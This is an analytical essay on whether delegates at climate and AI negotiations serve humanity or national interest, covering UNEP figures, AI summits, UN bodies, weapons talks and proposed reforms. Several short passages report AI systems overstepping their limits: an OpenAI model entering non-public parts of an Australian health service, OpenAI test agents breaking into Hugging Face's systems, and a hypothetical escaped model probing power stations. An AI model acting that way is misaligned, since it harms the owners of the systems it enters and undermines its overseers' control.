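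The failure probably did less damage than the headlines suggested. Two Melbourne climate researchers quoted by Carbon Brief call cover decisions "add-ons to the formal negotiation process", and around 80 countries separately signed the electricity target as a voluntary pledge. The lack of an agreement on cutting emissions seems more serious, but it got much less attention.

### How far short?

Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates how far governments' pledges fall short of their goals. It published its latest figures in October 2026, in a summary that Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces. The table shows cuts in global emissions from 2025 levels.

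| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries fully carry out their new pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to keep warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed for the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C still possible | 18% | 45% |

By 2035, the pledges would deliver roughly half of the emissions cuts needed to limit warming to 2°C, and between a quarter and a third of those needed for 1.5°C. UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will exceed 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C. In its best case, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, which would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air.

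The emissions gap for 2035 is 16 billion tonnes. It would be 25 billion under the 1.5°C scenario UNEP used in 2025. The smaller figure doesn't reflect progress, because UNEP replaced the old scenario after governments had waited too long for it to be possible.

The talks look better when compared with what people expected before the Paris Agreement. The presidency's *Draft text* of the pact (UNFCCC, 2026) puts expected warming at more than 4°C "according to some projections" before the agreement, and at about 2.6°C now if countries carry out their plans. Diplomats have an interest in making their own process look effective, and "some projections" is vague. EconoTimes, relaying Al Jazeera, reports a smaller improvement, from about 3.6°C by 2100 under the policies in place in 2015 to about 2.6°C in a current estimate from the research project Climate Action Tracker, with little progress since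 2021.

UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming under current policies and, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), 2.6°C if governments keep their commitments. A year earlier, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), it expected 2.3–2.5°C if governments fully implemented their pledges. These yearly comparisons are rough, because changes in method can move the estimates by a tenth of a degree.

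So the outlook may have improved by about one degree since 2015. That would spare people a great deal of suffering, but it is hard to know how much of the improvement to credit to delegates. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, thanks largely to German subsidies, Chinese factories and the engineers who made panels cheap. The governments behind those policies wanted jobs and secure energy as well as a stable climate. The Paris Agreement may have encouraged investors to expect more clean energy, in which case its negotiators deserve some of the credit. Over the past decade, 124 countries increased their emissions and only 63 reduced them.

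### The islands and the 1.5°C limit

Small island states had unusual influence over the world's stated goal for limiting warming. They formed an alliance in 1990, and by Copenhagen they were campaigning for a limit of 1.5°C when most large countries preferred 2°C. In Paris, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, helped assemble a "High Ambition Coalition" that came to include the EU and the United States. The Paris Agreement commits its members to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. In return, vulnerable countries had to accept a statement that the agreement's article on climate losses gave them no basis for claiming liability or compensation.

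The islands' delegates had no authority to represent humanity, since Tuvalu has only about 10,000 citizens, and they had an obvious national reason to want the limit. Island states produce well under 1 per cent of the world's emissions, so strict limits would be a small burden on them and might save them from the sea. But because their interest coincided with the common good, they could help people elsewhere by pursuing it. A farmer in the Nile Delta has much the same interest in the height of the sea as a Tuvaluan fisherman, and de Brum may have served that farmer better than Egypt's delegates did.

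A better test is a case where the two interests conflict. The Marshall Islands earns money by registering foreign ships, and its registry is one of the world's three largest. In 2021 it joined the Solomon Islands in proposing a levy of $100 on every tonne of greenhouse gases that ships emit. The country seems to have been willing to pay for a wider good, although the levy would also have raised money for vulnerable countries.

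The island states do not always agree with each other. In Antalya, Tuvalu's climate minister, Maina Talia, called fossil-fuel language a "red line", but Chatterjee and Kung report that some members of the island alliance did not support the roadmap.

### "Demanded of us by 7 billion people"

Yeb Saño had already appealed to the other delegates in Doha in 2012, a year before his fast in Warsaw. While Typhoon Bopha was killing hundreds of people in the Philippines, he told them that their work was not about what their "political masters" wanted: "It is about what is demanded of us by 7 billion people."

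Few delegates have claimed a mandate from humanity as openly as Yeb Saño of the Philippines, who fasted during the 2013 climate talks in Warsaw. Nobody had given him that mandate, and most of the world's seven billion people had never heard of the meeting. His demands also suited his country, which is poor and lies in the path of many storms. The talks set up an international mechanism on the losses that climate change causes, but governments had been negotiating about it since before his fast.

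Saño's government limited what he could do. The Philippines kept building coal-fired power stations and left him out of its delegation to the next COP, in Lima. He later ran Greenpeace in Southeast Asia, where he no longer answered to a government but also had no vote in the talks.

Delegates from vulnerable countries often go further than Saño did and accuse large emitters of bad faith. *Theorizing Sartre's Bad Faith in International Relations* (Heinrichs and O'Loughlin, 2024) examines this charge in 399 speeches that national leaders gave at three climate summits. In negotiation theory, people act in bad faith when they do not mean what they promise, or join talks that they hope will fail. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre meant something more like self-deception, in which a person treats her own choices as fixed facts to avoid responsibility for them. A minister does this when she says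 that her country simply is an oil producer, even though issuing new drilling licences is a choice.

Heinrichs and O'Loughlin argue that large emitters often confirmed the charge by responding with projection, distortion, displacement or rationalisation. Since 2020, rich countries including the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Norway have issued two thirds of the world's new oil and gas licences. Norway's objection in Antalya therefore seems less of a sacrifice, because a non-binding pact would not have stopped it from drilling.

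The speeches are much weaker evidence about what leaders privately intended. If denying bad faith can count as a symptom of it, an honest government has trouble showing that it is honest. A leader may also sincerely promise to cut emissions and then lose the vote at home, as Clinton would have if he had sent Kyoto to the Senate. Heinrichs and O'Loughlin acknowledge that the division between emitters and vulnerable countries leaves out governments in vulnerable countries that deceive their own poor. Still, Sartre's idea fits Hoffmann's point that states choose their goals.

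### Why the ozone treaty worked

National delegates have solved a global environmental problem at least once. In the 1970s chemists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs, and later tightened it into a near-total ban. Every UN member has joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

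The delegates in Montreal had a much easier problem than the delegates in Kyoto, though they were no more devoted to humanity. American officials estimated that the treaty would cost their country roughly $20 billion over several decades and prevent trillions of dollars in damage, mostly from skin cancer deaths. The United States would have come out ahead even if it had acted alone, so it had no reason to free-ride.

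Poorer countries had less to gain from the treaty and more to lose, so it gave them reasons to join. Countries that stayed outside lost customers, because members stopped buying CFCs from them, and later products that contained CFCs. Developing countries also got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover their additional costs. These payments were affordable because a few companies made most of the CFCs and could make substitutes.

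Some producers did eventually break the ban. In 2018 scientists noticed that the amount of one banned gas, CFC-11, in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should. Air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell again. Inspectors could hardly have searched every factory in China, but they didn't need to, because CFCs escape into the air, where anyone can sample them.

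Fossil fuels run most of the world's transport and industry, and for a long time their substitutes were expensive. A government that cuts emissions also pays now for benefits that go mostly to other countries and later generations. For many countries, national interest and the common good coincided on CFCs, but on coal they have begun to coincide only where solar power has become cheaper. Diplomatic success may therefore owe a good deal to the chemists and engineers who made substitutes cheaper.

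### What carries over to AI

The number of countries that matter most for AI is closer to the number for CFCs than for coal. Emissions are more concentrated than a conference of nearly 200 delegations suggests, since China, the United States and India produce more than half of the annual total, but the other countries' emissions still matter. Copenhagen suggests that if a few leaders try to negotiate an AI agreement on everyone's behalf, the governments they leave out may reject it, sometimes with good reason.

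The slow pace of the talks is less encouraging. Governments took 18 years to get from Kyoto to Paris, and they now revise their pledges every five years. According to UNEP, five more years of emissions at the current level would add about 0.1°C to peak warming. This harm is gradual, so delegates who fail one year can still do something useful the next. AI developers release new generations of models in months, so a pledge revised every five years would be out of date almost as soon as a government made it. Governments might also have no time to hold another conference after a mistake with a very capable system.

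Satellite maps of the ozone hole and the fear of skin cancer made voters in rich countries care about a gas they could not see. Climate negotiators have had heatwaves, storms and temperature records to point to. AI has no equivalent of the ozone hole, and no instrument measures how close developers are to losing control of a model. AI negotiators also do not yet have an agreed number like 1.5°C, which lets UNEP embarrass governments every October by reporting how far their pledges fall short.

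Checking compliance is also harder for AI than for greenhouse gases, though emissions estimates are uncertain too. UNEP's figure for 2025 was 58.4 billion tonnes, give or take 5.5 billion. But a government cannot hide a fleet of coal-fired power stations, and it has little reason to keep their output secret. Large data centres are also visible and use a great deal of power, but an inspector who finds one still doesn't know what its owners are running on it.

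The biggest difference between climate and AI talks is probably AI's military value. A country that pauses its AI research may fear that a rival will use AI to defeat it, a fear that closing coal mines does not usually raise, so relative gains matter much more in AI talks. Climate talks failed to meet their main goal even without this problem, so they may make AI cooperation look easier than it is.

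On the other hand, a catastrophe from AI might kill the leaders who allowed it, along with their voters, within a few years. Few climate negotiators have had such a selfish reason to succeed. Restraining only the most dangerous AI projects would also disrupt much less of the economy than replacing fossil fuels does.

Paris-style pledges would suit some AI problems much better than others. Every tonne of carbon a country avoids emitting helps a little, whatever its neighbours do, so a climate agreement is still worth having if most countries only partly keep it. Sharing reports of medical AI failures is similar, because each country that reports them makes patients elsewhere safer. But where safety depends on every country's restraint, a partly kept agreement might achieve almost nothing.

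## How have states behaved in AI negotiations so far?

Governments have made few promises about AI that others could verify they had kept. Since 2023 they have issued four summit declarations, adopted several UN resolutions and negotiated one human rights treaty, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about accidents. Delegates' many speeches about humanity are weaker evidence of what a government wants than the wording it fought over, the texts it refused to sign and what it stands to lose from its position.

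### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration. They called for safe AI "for the good of all" and warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the summit that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI. The principle is fair, but one would also expect it from a government that the United States had cut off from the best AI chips a year earlier. Britain, the host, had national reasons too, since its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said he wanted the country to be the home of AI safety regulation.

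| Summit | Who endorsed the most widely supported text | Who declined |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No major AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | No major AI power |

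The Paris statement promised inclusive and sustainable AI "for people and the planet". US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that the United States intended to stay ahead. Britain complained that the statement was vague about global governance and neglected national security. Its government added that it would only join initiatives in Britain's national interest.

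We can infer little about Britain's motives from its refusal to sign the statement. Britain may simply have been following the United States, as some people suspected, but someone who cared only about humanity could also have refused, because the statement neglected the most serious dangers. The French hosts used the week to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, while the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. It could do both because the declaration was voluntary and mostly concerned spreading AI's benefits. The declaration had more signatories than Bletchley's mainly because more countries were invited. Still, it is easier to get ninety signatures for access to AI, which nearly every government wants, than for limits on it.

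### From American sponsorship to an American "no"

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, sponsored by the United States. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Neither went to a vote, so the United States and China, though rivals, had each accepted the other's text.

In August 2025 the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, again without a vote, creating the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the UN's scientific panel. Both deal only with non-military AI and neither can bind governments, so no state gave up much by accepting them. Consensus in the Assembly is also weaker evidence of agreement than consensus in a forum where every state has a veto, because an opponent in the Assembly can demand a vote but will probably lose it.

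The United States demanded a vote in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. It lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. In two years the country had gone from sponsoring UN work on AI to voting against it. Americans had elected a new president in that time and the delegates had new instructions, though humanity's interests in AI can hardly have reversed.

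### Two meetings of the Security Council

On 24 September 2025 the Council held an open debate on AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, warned that AI might one day operate beyond anyone's control, "putting humanity as a whole at risk", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

The American representative dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as one of several ideological fixations that endanger progress. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. He also argued that too much regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest".

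This argument appealed to humanity's good, and it has some merit, since a world body with real power over AI could fall under the influence of repressive governments. But it also suits the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The US government can already regulate those companies and would have to share that power under a UN regime. National interest is enough to explain the American position, though the delegate may also have sincerely believed the argument.

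China's executive vice-minister for foreign affairs, Ma Zhaoxu, urged countries to reach a consensus on global AI governance and steer the technology towards inclusiveness. National interest can explain this as well as concern for humanity can. China has a veto in the UN Security Council and many friendly governments in the General Assembly, so it has more influence over rules made at the UN than over rules made in Washington. A general call for inclusiveness also would not have restricted anything the Chinese government does with AI at home.

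African leaders spoke more concretely. Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, the president of Somalia, warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, pointed out that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people and 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. They were asking for things their own countries needed, and well over a billion people need the same things. As with the small islands and the 1.5°C limit, a delegate from a poor country can sometimes do a lot for humanity by representing her own country.

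France called the meeting of 23 September 2026 while it held the Security Council's presidency. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI was a matter for the Council because it gives more people access to dangerous expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. The argument is sound, but France is also one of the Council's five permanent members with a veto, so it gains influence whenever an important subject moves there.

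Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The American position was a little softer than a year earlier, because he objected to where dialogue might lead rather than to dialogue itself. China again presented itself as the defender of a common good and invited states to join the organisation it had founded in Shanghai. Beijing's support for the UN evidently doesn't stop it from promoting a forum in which China has a head start. The meeting was a briefing, so none of these delegates had to agree to anything.

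### Human rights and access in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares the national statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law". The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan, Türkiye and a group of states that promotes cooperation on AI capacity did not mention human rights either.

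The scholars are probably right to conclude that a human rights approach divides governments, but a short speech is weak evidence of what a government opposes. Japan, for example, had signed a treaty on AI and human rights the year before. Uruguay's delegate asked for something that the statement from its own bloc, the Group of 77, left out. The bloc includes many governments, some of which jail their critics, and a joint statement can include only what all of them will tolerate.

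The European position deserves the same suspicion. EU law already imposes many duties on AI companies to protect people's rights, so a similar global rule would require little change from the EU and would burden its competitors. The rule could still be a good one, because a person whom the police wrongly identify with facial-recognition software needs rights regardless of the EU's motives.

Delegates agreed much more about access to AI, which the scholars identify as the one recurring theme that might produce commitments. States can strike a bargain here that serves their national interests, because importers want the technology and exporters want to sell it. But "access" can mean either buying a subscription from a foreign company or being able to build and run a system at home, and the difference matters greatly to a country that fears dependence. The silence about human rights matters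 because access also includes a government buying AI software to find dissidents.

The statements contained very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace and security. Delegates therefore contributed most on the subject where agreement was easiest. They meet again in New York in May 2027.

### A warning channel between two rivals

The most direct agreement on dangerous AI came from two governments acting in their own interests. On 20 September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He left export controls on chips out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the meeting was part of a round of trade talks.

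Within a week, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to set up the channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue". Yet the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

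If an American company's model escaped from a test and started probing Chinese power stations, officials in Beijing might mistake this for an American attack and retaliate. A prompt warning would make that mistake less likely. It would help both countries without giving either much of an advantage, so relative gains would be little concern. It would also help people in Seoul and Manila, who had no part in the talks but would suffer in a war between the two countries, so the externality here is a benefit. The warning channel could therefore pass the outcome test even though national interest fully explains why both governments wanted it.

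The protection for third parties is patchy, though. A channel between the United States and China would not have warned Australia about an intrusion in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion on the day of the Council's September meeting.

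The alert channel may not warn Beijing either. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Without a threshold, an official who doesn't want to admit an embarrassing failure can decide it was too minor to report. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither.

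The governments had promised an exchange no later than November, but as of November 17 they had not announced a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might control or stifle the technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. These reports do not make clear whether officials held the promised exchange or what came of it.

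Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips also continued. Three days before the meeting, a journalist had asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, repeated Fu Cong's lines about humanity's common wealth and exclusive circles, according to China News Service. She may well have meant what she said, but China was not part of the agreement. The ministry had earlier endorsed both a central role for the UN and direct talks with Washington, as Xinhua reported, but most of humanity is not represented in the direct talks.

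### A treaty with a choice about companies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024. The EU and non-European countries such as the United States, Canada and Japan also took part in the negotiations. The negotiators argued most about private companies, which build nearly all the leading AI systems.

The United States wanted the treaty to cover public authorities, and companies only if a government chose to include them. The EU wanted companies covered too. Under the compromise, each party must apply the treaty's obligations to public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the same obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party declares its choice when it joins.

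If a private hospital used a diagnostic system that often missed cancer in black patients, those patients could rely on the treaty's rules on discrimination and remedies in a country that applied the full obligations to companies. A country that chose other measures would still have to address the problem but could try to do so far more leniently, so the patients' protection would depend on which country they were in.

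American companies had the most to lose from strict rules, so national interest explains the American position well enough. Domestic politics could also explain it, because a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the US Senate, and a negotiator who wanted strict rules for companies might have expected the Senate to reject them. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart, because both would lead the negotiator to ask for the same wording.

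The EU had just written its own AI Act, which covered companies, so it was asking others to accept burdens that its firms would bear anyway. European governments were less eager to restrict themselves. The treaty lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence.

In early 2023, the committee also moved the drafting into a closed group of governments at the request of the United States, Euractiv reported. Campaign groups could attend the full committee but not the sessions where delegates settled the wording. Secrecy makes concessions easier, but here it shut out some of the few people who might have spoken for patients, migrants and others without their own delegate.

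### Autonomous weapons

Most governments say they want binding rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia among the three, to hold further consultations on these weapons. But the main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The count is the campaign's own, but other reports also describe a clear majority in support.

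Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to the proposal. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the sequence of drafts is revealing:

- The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- On Friday afternoon it became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anybody in the room seemed to understand.
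- After further concessions it became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements.
- At about two on Saturday morning, states considered a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

States have until 2028 to develop this instrument, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The result means less to civilians in war zones, because it does not require any army to act differently.

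The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions that would allow agreement to "negotiations" of any kind. This may have been true, but it was also convenient, because a delegate without authority to agree can't be talked into a concession. Whether it was true matters for judging the delegate but much less for judging Russia, since the conference lasted five days and Moscow could have sent new instructions at any time. A year earlier, Russia's representative had told the Security Council that AI might widen the gap between rich and poor countries and cause new conflicts, but Russia's concern about conflict did not extend to limiting its own weapons.

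Russia and the United States both develop autonomous weapons and want to be free to develop and use them, so national interest explains their resistance. An official who sincerely believed that precise autonomous weapons could spare civilians, or that enemies would ignore a ban, could still have agreed to negotiate and made that argument in the talks.

The supporters of a treaty also had interests. None of the seven sponsors is a leading military power, and a ban would protect them from stronger armies while requiring them to give up little. Pakistan told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on what the conference decided. In 2025 Pakistan's defence minister had complained to the Security Council about the use of autonomous munitions in that year's conflict with India. China's position is less clear. In 2018 its delegates supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal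 weapons but not on developing them, and they have since defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that a ban might cover very few real ones.

None of this makes the two sides equivalent, since a ban would also protect civilians in other countries.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to his office, the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, and use of AI for good purposes.

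Britain would gain prestige from such an agreement, and its AI Security Institute is unusually well placed to carry out independent checks. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so for now his government is asking other countries for commitments that it has not imposed on companies at home. It may be avoiding a difficult law, or it may have reasonably judged that one medium-sized country can't control AI by itself. The proposal is too new to tell which. Britain would give better evidence of concern for humanity by offering to report its own government's failures as well as those of American companies.

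Trump had rejected global AI rules eleven days earlier, and the G20 works by consensus, so the compact will probably need wording that Washington doesn't regard as regulation. Incident reporting may be the easiest part to agree on, because the United States and China have already accepted the idea between themselves. If they extended it to the whole G20, Australia would get a warning the next time a foreign model entered one of its health databases. Kenya isn't a G20 member, so it would depend on the African Union, which is, to pass the warning on.

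## Could different mandates and procedures make delegates serve humanity better?

Most of the delegates in those AI talks did what their governments sent them to do. Reformers who want something else could free delegates from instructions, change their job, let people who are absent from the talks speak, or rewrite the instructions.

### Freeing people from instructions

Someone who serves in a personal capacity sits on a body as an individual and takes no instructions from a government. The European Union's treaties require the same independence of its 27 Commissioners. Article 100 of the UN Charter requires it of UN staff and bars governments from trying to influence them. In AI talks, the main example is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which began work in 2026.

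| | Who chooses them | What they can decide | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commissioners | Governments nominate them, and the European Parliament approves them as a group | Which EU laws to propose, and how to enforce existing ones | Parliament, but only all at once, or the Commission's president, one at a time |
| UN staff | The Secretary-General | How to carry out what member states have asked for | The Secretary-General |
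| The AI panel's 40 members | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints them | What their own reports contain | The founding resolution names nobody, but terms end after three years |

The panel's rules make it hard for one government to fill it with its supporters. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments could nominate candidates but could not fill a seat themselves.

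Many politicians have doubted that international officials can be independent. In 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who wanted three people to replace the UN's single Secretary-General, said that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. Dag Hammarskjöld, then Secretary-General, replied in a lecture at Oxford that an international official may have sympathies but must stay aware of them and keep them out of his work.

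Some of the best evidence on this comes from the International Court of Justice, whose 15 judges promise to be impartial. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) examined the court's cases from 1946 to 2004. Judges voted for the state that had appointed them about 90 per cent of the time. They also favoured states about as rich as their own and, on weaker evidence, states with similar political systems and cultures. Military alliances seemed to make little or no difference.

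Ma and Guo (2018), in *Are ICJ judges biased?*, repeated the analysis for 2005 to 2016. Judges with no tie to either side voted for each side about half the time, while judges appointed by a party voted for that party 88 or 89 per cent of the time. The effects of wealth and democracy had disappeared, but judges still favoured respondents that shared their country's language. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, found that when the judges disagree, they split much as their home countries do in the General Assembly.

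These figures need careful interpretation. A state with no judge of its own nationality on the Court may appoint one for the case, and it will naturally look for somebody sympathetic. A judge may also find her own country's argument convincing because she studied law there. Ma and Guo stress that they did not show conscious bias. Dyevre used only divided votes, so his study leaves out cases where nationality made no visible difference.

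One biased judge also affects the outcome less than one might expect from the 90 per cent figure. Suppose that fourteen judges are each as likely to vote for a state as against it, and that the fifteenth, the state's own judge, votes for it 90 per cent of the time. The state's chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to about 58 per cent, because its judge's vote decides the case only when the others split seven to seven. If the other side has a judge too, the two biases roughly cancel out.

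When a single official controls a budget, no colleagues from other countries can offset her national bias. Gehring and Schneider (2018), in *Towards the Greater Good?*, found that when a country supplies the EU's Commissioner for Agriculture, its share of the whole EU budget rises by an average of one percentage point, worth €850 million a year. Commissioners swear to serve the general interest, and many probably believe that they do. So freeing delegates from government instructions doesn't end their national loyalty, and it is safer to give that freedom to a large group from many countries than to one powerful person.

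The AI panel is large and mixed, but people still distrust parts of it. Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly appointed the members because it thought the Russian nominee was too close to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Companies may be a bigger worry than governments. Four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel's first report named its donors but not the amounts they gave, and omitted the members' declarations of interests. They call this a lack of transparency rather than evidence of capture, which seems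 fair.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is not allowed to tell governments what to do, but it can publish quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September, two days before the Security Council met, the panel released a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel concluded, without needing any government's approval, that stopping the agents did not guarantee that people can reliably control such systems, and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

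Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, line by line. This is slow, since its reports take six or seven years, and it lets reluctant states soften the wording. But a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute that sentence in a negotiation. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that his side wanted governments to have a slight link to the AI panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed giving governments any channel for influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise, in which an advisory council could amend and approve reports by a two-thirds majority. That would have won the panel some political support without giving anyone a veto. The panel that governments created instead is freer to publish findings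 they dislike, but they can also ignore those findings more easily.

### Letting a neutral chair write the text

Delegates can behave differently under the same instructions if someone else writes the draft. The UN conference on the law of the sea, which negotiated from 1973 to 1982 on issues ranging from fishing to the passage of warships, found this after its members had submitted many rival proposals. In 1975 it asked its committee chairs to write a single text that committed no one. Delegates criticized the text, the chairs revised it, and later rules allowed a change only if it had wide support and made consensus more likely.

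Tommy Koh, a diplomat from Singapore, took on one of the hardest subjects, how much companies should pay to mine metals from the deep seabed. Developing countries expected enormous profits and wanted high charges, while industrial countries feared that high charges would destroy the industry. Koh used a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that estimated what a mine would earn under different terms, so delegates could test their demands. Under the eventual compromise, a company could pay little until it had recovered its costs and a larger share if the mine did very well, so the two sides no longer had to agree on how profitable mining would be.

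The same device might work for AI. If importers think a safety rule will prevent many accidents and exporters think it will prevent few, they could agree on light inspections that become stricter once reported accidents pass a certain number.

A single text also eases the domestic pressure on a delegate. She can criticise the chair's draft without offering a concession of her own, and her minister can accept a compromise from Singapore that he would have rejected from a rival. In the earlier safety-scale example, the two countries could agree on anything from 50 to 60. An exporter who bargains hard might get 50, but a chair who cares about accident victims can propose 60. But the Antalya Pact was also a presidency's draft, and it failed because no wording satisfied both camps.

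Jonas Tallberg, a Swedish political scientist who compared chairs in European, trade and environmental talks, found that they help states reach agreements but also tilt those agreements towards their own interests. Koh's country, Singapore, had little stake in mining charges but, as one of the world's busiest ports, cared a great deal about the free passage of ships. A conference can reduce this bias by choosing chairs whose countries have little stake in the subject and by letting delegates replace a chair they no longer trust.

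The chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue already draft text. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the chairs, who are the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must now hold consultations "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, in time for a review in September 2027. South Korea makes many of the world's memory chips, so its ambassador has a stake in decisions about hardware and might leave that part of the drafting to the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis.

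### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

Koh could not overcome American opposition to the seabed rules. The conference adopted its convention in 1982 by 130 votes to 4. The United States voted against it, largely because of the mining rules, and has never joined. By the time of the vote, the Americans knew that their companies had some of the best mining technology.

States had found it easier to agree about the Moon. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, two years before anybody landed there, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that no country could claim it. Each knew that the other might arrive first. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had explained in 1962 that people who don't know how a rule will affect them have a selfish reason to choose a fair one.

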